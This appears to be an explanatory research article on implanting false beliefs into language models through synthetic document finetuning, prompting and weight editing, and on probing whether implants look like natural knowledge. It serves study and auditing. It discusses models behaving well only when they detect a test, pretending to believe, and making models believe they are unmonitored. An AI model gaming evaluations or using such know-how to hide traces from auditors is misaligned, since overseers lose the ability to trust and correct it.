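# Criteria for judging whether implanted knowledge is represented like naturally learned knowledge

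## Implanted facts, how they are put into a model, and how its insides are read

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large sample of it, and it picks up facts in the process. Most of these facts are naturally learned, meaning they come from the ordinary training data. Researchers can also put a claim into a model on purpose. Such a claim is called an implanted fact, and it is usually false.

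A common example comes from baking. Cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, on tens of thousands of made-up documents in which the right temperature is 450°F and the butter goes into the batter frozen. The model then gave matching baking advice. The true claim that the implant should displace, here 350°F, is called the reference fact. The advice alone doesn't show whether the model now represents 450°F the way it represents naturally learned facts, or whether the training only changed what it tends to write.

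Researchers have practical reasons to make a model believe something false. One is to build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known belief or behaviour so that researchers can test methods on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained hidden quirks into models and auditing teams tried to find them. Another use is in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) suggests the option of making it believe something false, such as that nobody is evaluating it. A third use is to replace dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect information about hazardous topics, and the models then almost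 always gave the incorrect version, even under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

These uses need different depths of implant. An implant meant to keep a misbehaving model unsure of its own situation may only need to create some doubt, as Wang and colleagues note. Testing an interpretability method, which reads what goes on inside a model, needs a deeper implant. If the implant leaves marks that no natural fact has, the method can succeed on the model organism by detecting those marks and then fail on an ordinary model. Slocum and colleagues found a simple example of such a mark. When they asked their models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often mentioned the implanted fact.

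### Four classes of plausibility

Some falsehoods are much harder to implant than others. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false facts into four classes, which Sutradhar and Roger later reused with new examples.

| Class | Relation to what the model has learned | Example of an implanted fact |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | The event postdates the training data, so nothing there contradicts the claim | Assad's regime swiftly crushed an uprising in December 2024 |
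| Before the knowledge cutoff | The claim contradicts recent events in the data, but not basic world knowledge | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | A technical claim that sounds plausible and fails on inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | The claim conflicts with basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

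The cake fact is in the egregious class, along with the claim that the Berlin Wall was a Western fabrication. Besides the oven setting, its full version includes the claim that professional bakers add olive oil, vinegar and a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter.

The classes are heuristics. Slocum and colleagues checked them by giving the unmodified model multiple-choice questions, each with one true and one false option, and recording the probability it assigned to the false one. This probability predicted fairly well how strongly an implant would take hold, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

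For events after the cutoff, the researchers picked newsworthy ones that tended to be surprising, such as the fall of Assad's regime, so the model often rated the false version as more likely even before it was implanted. Success with these events shows that a model can take in a new claim, but not that it gave up an old one.

### Three routes into the model

The easiest way to implant a fact is with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts. This doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each fact, all as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between descriptions of the true world and the false one.

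Direct weight editing changes a single association between a subject and an object. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes ROME, an early editor on which many later ones build, using the example of moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York. ROME treats one part of one layer as a lookup table. The key is a vector *k* that the model computes from the subject "Eiffel Tower", and the output *v* carries what the model retrieves about the tower. ROME searches for a replacement vector *v\** that leads the model to predict "New York", then solves a linear system for a small (rank-one) change Δ to the weight matrix *W*, so that (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v\**.

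Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a newer editor of the same family. AlphaEdit also searches for a layer that holds the old fact and computes a weight change that links the subject to the new object. To protect everything else, it requires that the change have no effect on keys gathered from other text, in this case 20,000 Wikipedia samples. In symbols, Δ*K*₀ = 0, where the columns of *K*₀ are those keys.

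For the cake, the edit reads "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F". Longer stories fit this format badly, and Slocum and colleagues had to cut each one into single-sentence edits. They explain that a short edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't link the result to Kansas. If the sentence includes more context, the vector that should represent the subject also carries the rest of the sentence, and the edit attaches to the wrong thing. Generating more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

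Other studies have also found problems with weight editors. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of them did poorly on event-level facts even when making a single edit. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a competing editor, reports that ROME lost almost all its effect on two Llama models over long streams of edits, while on Qwen3-8B its edits also affected unrelated facts.

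The third route is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which imitates the way a model learns facts in the first place. The version that Slocum and colleagues recommend goes as follows:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the implanted fact is true. For the cake this covers what professional bakers do at 450°F, why it supposedly works and what follows from it.
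2. Have a language model list kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each kind.
3. Have it write the documents, criticise them and revise them. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, where a token is a word or a piece of one.
4. Put the same short tag at the front of every synthetic document, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
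5. Train the model on the mixture to predict each next token, as in its original training.

The last step trains the model to reduce the loss −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gives low probability to the token that comes next. The researchers "mask" the tag by setting *m*ₜ to 0 for its tokens and to 1 for all others, so the model receives the tag as input but isn't trained to produce it. The model then learns to mention the fact mainly after the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the implanted fact tends to appear in answers to unrelated questions.

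Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, did not want that restraint. They and their colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, because they needed the model to act on the fact during tests. They also report that when a finished chat model is trained on plain documents, its responses can trail off into gibberish, as between 2% and 10% did in gpt-oss-120b. These training choices also affect how an implanted fact scores on tests of the model's internals.

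The main practical drawback of SDF is that it needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with a hybrid method. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in a marked slot in the prompt, and then filled the slot with facts the model had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. The hybrid model still abandoned the new fact more easily than models trained with ordinary SDF when a user pushed back.

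SDF has uses besides implanting falsehoods. Anthropic lists it among the steps it uses to align Claude, training the model on documents that accord with the constitution Anthropic wrote for it.

### What the models do afterwards

Researchers say that a model "believes" a fact, which Wang and colleagues define loosely as behaving consistently with the fact in a wide range of contexts. Slocum and colleagues compared the three routes by this standard in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. To measure generality, they set tasks in which the fact matters only indirectly. For example, they asked a model with the cake implant to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. To measure robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something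 false and should answer from first principles, or they had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted facts generalised well but often did not hold up when challenged. Edited facts generalised poorly. SDF facts usually generalised well and withstood challenges, except for the egregious ones. The judge, another language model, skipped ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only answers that were clearly consistent with either the implanted fact or the true one.

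Implants of egregious facts held up in some tests and failed in others. A model with the inverse-cube implant used the cubic law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. In a separate experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of thinking had a negligible effect on the implants. In one cake transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Showing a model a detailed account of the true facts, as if from a web search, weakened SDF implants substantially. But false search results shifted the unmodified model by a comparable amount for most classes of fact, so this test may measure reliance on search results more than the depth of the implant.

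A more basic problem is that a model pretending to believe a fact can behave like one that believes it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeated the four main behavioural tests of Wang and colleagues on a Llama model whose system prompt told it to pretend that a false fact was true. The model scored 100% on all four, and close to that with added prompts meant to shake the belief. In Slocum and colleagues' version, however, the pretending model did badly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped the fact much more often than the SDF model did in scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, at least for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff. That is decent evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to play a role. But this evidence depends on finding a situation that gives a pretending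 model a reason to stop, and a more capable model might keep pretending anyway.

### Reading and changing the insides

The alternative is to look at the model's computation. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. The numbers in a token's vector at a given layer are called its activations.

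An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts such as grammatical tense or honesty as directions in this space. If *d* is the direction for a concept and *h* is an activation, the dot product *d*·*h* measures how far *h* points in that direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) takes the hypothesis as the basis for steering.

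A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers collect activations for labelled examples and fit *w* and *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), a number between 0 and 1, is high for one label and low for the other. A truth probe is trained on true and false statements. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, setting *w* to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. An adversarial probe is also trained on implanted facts, so that it can find any direction that identifies them as false. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified most SDF implants as true, while adversarial probes detected all but the most plausible ones.

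Probes show that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. As *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes it, researchers take two inputs that differ in a controlled way, run the model on one, and overwrite the activations at a chosen layer with those from the other run. If the answer changes to match the other input's, that layer causally affects the answer. A causal locus for a fact is a layer, token position or component whose alteration changes whether the model produces that fact.

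A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation *h* as a sum Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where the directions *d*ᵢ come from a large learned dictionary and only a few of the strengths *f*ᵢ are above zero. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for from the texts that activate it most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as candidates until an intervention confirms them, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without explaining the computation.

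Representational similarity measures compare the overall geometry of two sets of activations, rather than single directions. For example, they can test whether statements that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other. Sutradhar and Roger use the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from the middle of the model into the words it makes more likely in the output. They use it to measure how strongly words like "false" and "incorrect" come up while the model is answering.

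In steering, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. They replace an activation vector *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is often the difference between average activations under two contrasting conditions and α sets the strength of the change. Researchers can also use steering to check a probe. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues shifted activations along the direction their truth probe had found and changed whether the model treated statements as true.

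## What it would mean for two facts to be represented alike

Suppose a model learned in ordinary training that water boils at 100°C at sea level, and researchers then used further training to implant the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Saying that the model represents these two facts alike can mean at least five things, each with its own kind of test.

| Kind of likeness | What it means | Usual test |
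|---|---|---|
| Truth mark | The model marks both facts as true | Truth probe |
| Indistinguishability | Nothing in the activations tells the implanted fact from the natural one | Adversarial probe |
| Location | The model stores and retrieves both in the same places | Activation patching |
| Features and geometry | Both activate the same dictionary features, and their activations have the same overall arrangement | Sparse autoencoder, similarity measure |
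| Response | The same change to the activations has the same effect on both | Steering |

A toy model with invented numbers shows how two facts can be represented alike by some criteria and differently by others. Each activation has two coordinates. The first is 3 for statements the model treats as true and −3 for those it treats as false. The second is 0 for naturally learned facts and 2 for anything learned in a late round of training, and the later layers ignore it. A natural truth is therefore at (3, 0) and a successful implant at (3, 2). A truth probe that reads the first coordinate gives both the same score, and if a researcher subtracts 6 from that coordinate, the model treats both as false. But a probe that reads the second coordinate separates them perfectly. A similarity measure that compares only the distances among the implants would miss this difference, because the training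 moved every implant by the same amount and left those distances unchanged.

Real implanted facts can also resemble naturally learned ones in some respects but not others. Slocum and colleagues found that truth probes classified most facts from a system prompt as true, except the egregious ones. But the model takes a prompted fact from its context instead of retrieving it from its weights, so the fact is represented as true without being stored where a learned fact would be. Weight editing matches the location by design, but the edited facts generalise poorly.

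Researchers usually test whether two facts are indistinguishable at a single layer, which doesn't settle whether the model represents them alike. The facts could look identical at that layer even if different components in earlier layers produced their representations.

### Standards for calling something a belief

Philosophers have asked when an internal state counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a mechanism by which a model tags sentences as true or false and uses the tag to determine what it writes. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

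Accuracy means the tags are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable test set. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier re-tested probes that another team had trained on plain statements like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

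Because an implanted falsehood can't be accurate, the accuracy requirement applies to the probe, which must be accurate on ordinary facts before anyone uses it on an implant. The philosophers considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, meaning that the model believes what its evidence supports. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test, though they allow that it may suit models trained on synthetic data. SDF trains models on such data, and after 40,000 documents that agree on 450°F, the belief is arguably reasonable.

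Coherence means that the tags are logically consistent and don't change when a statement is reworded. If a model tags "cakes bake at 450°F" as true, it should tag the denial as false and "450°F is the right oven temperature for cakes" as true. Coherence is also a weak criterion alone, since a tag for "most Westerners believe it" would be roughly coherent too. Uniformity means that one method of reading the tag works across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because a truth tag that took a different form for every topic might exist, but nobody could find it where they didn't already know the answer.

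Use means that the tag marking a statement as true or false affects the output in the way a belief would. For example, suppose a model is advising someone who is about to walk out into the rain. If pushing the tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. The test is hard to apply because behaviour also depends on the model's goals. True beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, even though they behave quite differently.

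Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from the broader question of when activations represent any property *Z* of the input. She gives three criteria: information, use and misrepresentation.

The activations *h* contain information about *Z* if knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about *Z*. The amount of information is *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*), where *H* measures uncertainty. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never below *H*(*Z* | *h*), so subtracting that loss from *H*(*Z*) gives a lower bound on the information. For example, if *Z* is whether a statement is true and half the statements are true, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations contain at least 0.8 bits of information about truth.

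To test whether a model uses information about *Z*, Harding changes an activation so that probes for *Z* become less certain, leaves the rest of the activation alone, and checks whether the model performs worse on its task. The change has to make every plausible probe less certain, because nobody knows which decoding method the later layers use.

Misrepresentation means that the activations could in principle be wrong about *Z*. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model can represent a part of speech incorrectly.

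The amount of information an internal state carries can't show whether the state is mistaken or what it is about. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms over the eyes, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, despite the mistake. Probes have the same limitation. If a probe separates implanted facts from natural ones, the activations carry some information that correlates with that grouping, but it could concern falsity, recent training or the style of machine-written text.

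Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list of criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, since any label for truth can be applied to a false sentence. The dispute makes little difference here, because implanting a false fact is an attempt to make a model misrepresent something.

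| Standard | Kind of likeness it supports |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, coherence and uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Truth mark: they give reason to think that a probe reads truth, and still does so on the implant's topic |
| Information (Harding) | Truth mark, in part: the activations carry the distinction, whether or not the model uses it |
| Misrepresentation (Harding) | Truth mark: a false statement can carry the mark "true" |
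| Use (both) | Response, and also location when the intervention targets a particular layer or component |

None of these standards requires implanted and natural facts to be indistinguishable or to share the same features and geometry. A person can believe two facts while remembering that one came from school and the other from last week's newspaper. Herrmann and Levinstein also hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes the weights, so implanting a fact late doesn't disqualify it. Any requirement that implants be indistinguishable from natural facts has to be justified by what researchers want to do with them.

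### Which likeness a test needs

A criterion is necessary if failing it shows that two facts are not represented alike, and sufficient if passing it shows that they are. Most tests in this field are diagnostic, meaning that a result makes likeness more or less probable without settling the question. Harding expresses a similar reservation about her own three criteria, which she offers as building blocks for a theory of representation.

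One result of a test can be much more informative than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of deep implants pass some test and 60% of shallow ones do. A pass raises the odds that an implant is deep by a factor of only 1.5 (90/60). A fail divides those odds by 4, because 40% of shallow implants fail and only 10% of deep ones do.

Whether a criterion is necessary depends on the purpose, and three common purposes call for different kinds of likeness.

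Testing a lie detector requires statements that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks such examples, partly because a prompt meant to make a model lie may change what the model believes, which would make its false statement honest. Implanted facts could provide these examples. A model that believes the cake implant is making an honest mistake when it recommends 450°F, so a good detector should not flag it. If the same model recommends 350°F to mislead someone, the detector should flag the statement even though it is true. These labels are right only if the model marks 450°F as true and uses that mark. The paper likewise argues that, for model organisms in general, someone still has to establish what the fine-tuned model believes.

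When implanted facts are used to test a lie detector, a trace of how they were implanted does little harm as long as they appear equally often among the lies and the honest statements. If they appear only among the lies, the detector can score well by recognising implanted facts instead of lies.

These priorities reverse when the goal is to test a method for finding hidden behaviour. A trace of the training history can then ruin the test even if the model fully believes the fact. Slocum and colleagues told models trained on bare synthetic documents that they had recently been fine-tuned on some false information, and asked what it was. In a second version, they called the information true. The models named the implanted topic at similar rates in both versions, so its prominence gave it away, rather than any doubt about it. That prominence doesn't count against belief, but it makes an auditor's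 job artificially easy. An implant used to test auditing methods needs to be indistinguishable from naturally learned knowledge, at least to the methods under test.

The third purpose is to simulate a real belief, for example that nobody is monitoring the model. The model has to act on the belief in decisions that depend on it only indirectly, and keep doing so when it has reasons to doubt it. The truth mark and the response matter most. A trace matters only if the model can detect it and infer that the fact is suspect. Slocum and colleagues tested a version of this worry. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting the facts, and separately pasted the post into the prompts of models that already had implants. Neither step weakened the implants, though the researchers note that a more capable model might still draw the inference.

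### Natural facts as a yardstick

Natural facts differ from one another, although comparing an implant with "a natural fact" assumes they are alike. A model may have read many thousands of times that Paris is the capital of France, and read the length of some minor river only once. It learned some facts early in training and others near the end, and Slocum and colleagues cite work showing that activations encode this order. Natural facts also range from certain to disputed.

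A statement's wording can also affect how a model represents it. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth seemed to differ between statements about cities and their negations. In the same study, probes worked better at later layers as sentences became more logically complex. Two ordinary facts could therefore fail a test of whether they are represented alike.

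An implant should be judged against the spread of comparable natural facts. Suppose that a truth probe gives such facts an average score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and gives an implant 0.68. The implant is only 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and if the scores follow a bell curve, about one natural fact in nine scores lower. It would look odd only if compared with a fact like "Paris is the capital of France", which scores 0.97. Implants should also be compared as a group, because 20 implants that all scored near 0.68 would show a systematic shift, even though each score is unremarkable.

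The natural facts used as controls also have to be similar to the implant in topic, frequency and wording. Sutradhar and Roger made a matched true counterpart for each of their false facts. In their hybrid model, the Jacobian lens picked up words like "false" no more often for false facts than for honest recall of true ones. The rate for false facts would mean nothing without that comparison. Implants that consistently produced fewer such words than ordinary true facts would also differ from them. The best control might be a claim mixed into the model's training from an early stage, which would be nearly natural.

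### Falsity and having been implanted

Most implanted facts in these experiments are false, and most of the natural facts they are compared with are true. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the falsity or from the implanting. Separating these two causes requires four groups: natural truths, natural falsehoods (statements the model already rejects), implanted truths and implanted falsehoods.

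The invented readings below show why. They come from a direction in the activations on which known falsehoods score high. In one scenario the training leaves a trace on everything it implants, and in the other the model represents the false implants as doubtful without showing this in its answers.

| Group | Reading if training leaves a trace | Reading if the model doubts the implant |
|---|---|---|
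| Natural truth | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Natural falsehood | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Implanted truth | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Implanted falsehood | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A researcher who compares only natural truths with implanted falsehoods finds a difference of 2.0 in both scenarios and can't tell the scenarios apart. Adding implanted truths to the comparison separates the effect of implanting from the effect of falsity. Implanting accounts for 1.8 of the difference and falsity for 0.2 in the trace scenario, while implanting accounts for 0.1 and falsity for 1.9 in the doubt scenario. Among natural facts, falsity makes a difference of 3.0, so the falsity effect among implanted facts is about 7% of its normal size in the trace scenario and over 60% in the doubt scenario.

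Slocum and colleagues used this design for their adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into a single Llama 3.1 8B model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. When they left the implanted truths out of the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the implanted false facts about events before the knowledge cutoff. This fits the trace scenario at least in part, since a probe trained without those examples can succeed by detecting synthetic training.

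The same logic applies to training the model. Sutradhar and Roger put some true facts into the marked slot in their training prompts, because otherwise the slot would have become a sign that its contents were false.

Implanted truths are a good control only if they differ from the implanted falsehoods in nothing but truth, which is hard to arrange. A true implant usually repeats what the model already knows, while a false one contradicts it, so a probe might detect conflict with earlier training rather than falsity itself. Using events after the knowledge cutoff largely avoids this problem. Tone is another risk, because a probe could separate the two groups by wording alone if the documents about false facts express more surprise.

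### When a test finds no difference

If researchers do all this and find no significant difference between implanted and natural facts, the model may still represent them differently, because a small or noisy experiment can miss even a large difference.

To show equivalence, researchers must choose a margin in advance, the largest difference that wouldn't matter for their purpose. They then need enough data to rule out anything larger. In the standard procedure, two one-sided tests, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

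Suppose a difference in a truth probe's score is too small to matter if it falls within a margin of 0.10. A researcher compares five implants with five matched controls. The differences average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.24. It includes zero, so an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, but it also includes differences of more than twice the margin. With 100 pairs and the same average and spread, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.08. This interval excludes zero and lies within the margin, so the larger experiment shows a real difference that is too small to matter.

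Samples as small as five occur in real tests. In the adversarial test by Slocum and colleagues, three of the five false facts about events before the cutoff escaped detection. If those five were a random sample of such facts, the true share that escapes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The claim that nothing separates these facts covers every possible probe, but an experiment tries only a few. One useful check is to add an artificial difference to the activations, as large as the margin, and see whether the probe finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to find a natural difference is very little evidence that none exists. The margin should depend on the purpose of the comparison. For an auditing exercise, it could be the largest trace of implantation that doesn't make the auditing method work meaningfully better than it does on an ordinary model.

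### Pretending to believe

The role-play objection is that a model pretending to believe a fact can pass for one that believes it. This applies to every behavioural test of belief. Smith and colleagues see a similar problem in tests of deception. Language models readily take on roles, and when a model deceives in a fictional scenario, it is often unclear whether it intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions.

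The objection can also apply to internal tests. Truth probes classified most facts supplied in a prompt as true, even though models often abandon these facts when challenged. A model may therefore be able to represent a statement as true while playing a role.

A change in circumstances can distinguish a pretender from a believer if it matters only to the pretender. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining anyway, it is probably acting on habit.

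The harm scenarios that Slocum and colleagues gave their pretending model work on the same principle. Llama is trained to avoid harmful answers, so when a false answer would cause harm, that training should push a pretending model toward the true answer, which it still has. A model that believes the falsehood has no such conflict, because it does not represent its answer as harmful. This fits the finding that the pretending model more readily dropped subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff. The test is less informative for events after the cutoff, because the model has no true version to return to.

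A second experiment addresses the objection by changing the training. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic chats that each opened with a system prompt labelling the story false and telling the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed the prompt, the models no longer held the implanted facts. A warning at the top of each document, explaining that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief, had a much weaker effect and reduced only the egregious implants. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend directs the learning into a role-playing part of the model and leaves its normal, truthful part unchanged. If ordinary SDF also taught only a role, one might expect its implants to disappear just as easily, but they don't. The comparison is imperfect because these models learned to pretend in the presence of a particular prompt, whereas a model that learned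 to pretend all the time would have no such prompt to remove.

The harm test has a similar weakness, since a model that played its role consistently enough would also give the harmful answer. Smith and colleagues raise the deeper doubt that, at worst, there may be no fact of the matter about what current models believe.

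## Whether a truth probe trained on ordinary facts accepts implanted ones

The most direct way to test whether a model represents an implant as true is to train a probe only on ordinary true and false statements, such as statements about which cities are in which countries, and then apply it to both versions of the implanted story. If the model represents the cake implant as true, the probe should classify 450°F as true and the reference fact, 350°F, as false.

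### Building the probe

A logistic probe gives each activation *h* a probability of being true, *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

(1/*N*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*))) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

where *N* is the number of statements and *y*ᵢ is +1 for a true one and −1 for a false one. Each term in the sum is small when the score *w*·*h*ᵢ + *b* has the right sign and is far from zero. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

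A difference-of-means probe computes *w* without a search, as μ_T − μ_F, the difference between the average true and false activations. The threshold is usually halfway between those averages. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with true statements averaging (2, 3) and false ones (0, 1). Then *w* is (2, 2), and the halfway point (1, 2) gives a threshold of *w*·*h* = 6. An implanted statement at (1.5, 2) gives 7, one above the threshold, so the probe accepts it with probability σ(1), or 0.73. A reference fact at (1, 1.5) gives 5 and a probability of 0.27, so the probe rejects it.

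Logistic and difference-of-means probes can disagree. If the second coordinate also varied a lot with something unrelated to truth, such as sentence length, a logistic probe would give it less weight than the first, while a difference-of-means probe would weight both equally.

A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is almost no evidence that it detects truth. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear classifier can separate 200 statements under almost any labelling, even a random one. Before applying a probe to implanted facts, researchers therefore check that it works on topics it wasn't trained on.

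### The standard-probe experiment

Slocum and colleagues trained logistic probes on activations from layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B, taken at the last token of each item. They used 200 true and false items built from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real-world entities into 14 categories. Each item describes an entity, offers two categories and ends with an answer. For a Colombian airline, the answer "company" makes the item true and "plant" makes it false. They report that the probes generalised well to other sets of simple true and false statements.

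They then wrote 40 two-option questions for each implanted fact, with one option matching the implant and the other the reference fact. Each question becomes two statements, one for each answer. Their score, the implanted belief rate, is the share of questions on which the probe classifies the implanted answer as true and the reference answer as false.

The invented probabilities below show how the score works, with 0.5 as the threshold for "true".

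| Question | 450°F answer | 350°F answer | Counts towards the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | No, the probe calls both true |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | No, the probe calls both false |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.95 | No, the probe still favours the reference fact |

The probe accepts the implant on two questions out of four, but the implanted belief rate is only 25%. A probe that flipped an independent coin for each statement would also average 25%, because it would have to call the implanted answer true and the other answer false (½ × ½). A rate of 45% is well above that, though a reader who assumes that chance is 50% would mistake it for a failure. But a probe that always called exactly one of the two answers true, and chose it at random, would average 50%. Since the probe's outputs for the two answers are unlikely to be independent, the safest baseline is the unmodified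 model's rate on the same questions.

The rate also doesn't show which half of the test failed. If a probe calls the implanted answer true on 80% of questions and the reference answer false on 80%, the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. A model that treats both oven temperatures as acceptable would score zero, as would a model that had learned nothing. Reporting how often each of the four outcomes occurs would distinguish these cases.

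| Route | Standard truth probe | When the model is challenged |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | High rate for most facts, except the most egregious | Often abandons the fact |
| SDF | High rate for most facts, except the most egregious | Usually keeps the fact, except for some egregious ones |
| AlphaEdit | Not among the routes that Slocum and colleagues describe as passing | Tends to return to the true fact |

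For prompting and SDF, the high rates mean that the probe both accepts the implanted fact and rejects the reference fact. A model that had only become more likely to represent statements as true would not produce this result.

High rates mean less for false events set after the model's training cutoff. The unmodified model already leaned towards many of these, so a probe might accept them even if the model had not been trained on them. The rates also depend on the format. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice items with short chats that stated the answer in a sentence, the rates for prompting and SDF were more moderate. The unmodified model's rate was also high in this format, which suggests that the probe worked less well on chats.

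### Prompted facts pass and then collapse

Prompted facts do about as well as SDF facts on this probe, but models give them up much more easily. In one transcript, a model prompted with a false fact stated that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution by 52% to 48%. When asked what was false in that answer, it replied that the amendment had been defeated, with 59% of voters against it, so it could still retrieve the true result. Passing a standard truth probe is therefore not enough to show that a model has the kind of belief SDF can produce.

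One explanation is that the truth mark depends on the text the model is currently reading. A persuasive system prompt is a form of evidence, so a statement that fits it may get the mark while the prompt is the best evidence available. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, cite work by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement could shift a probe's output for that statement. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they reran their standard probe with a system prompt warning the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false. The implanted belief rate fell more for prompted facts than for SDF facts. Probing a model under challenge therefore distinguishes prompting from SDF better than probing it once in a neutral setting.

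The Jacobian lens, another way of reading activations, gives a different result for prompted facts. When Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the prompt of an unmodified Qwen3-8B, the lens picked up words like "false" well above the level for an empty prompt, so the model seems to have registered the facts as false. This doesn't necessarily contradict the probe experiment, because Qwen3-8B is a much smaller model and its prompts held a bare fact in a marked slot, whereas Slocum and colleagues picked their prompts for persuasiveness. Sutradhar and Roger also had the unmodified model read answers written by their trained model, since the unmodified model wouldn't have written such answers itself, but they found similar results when it read only the prompt.

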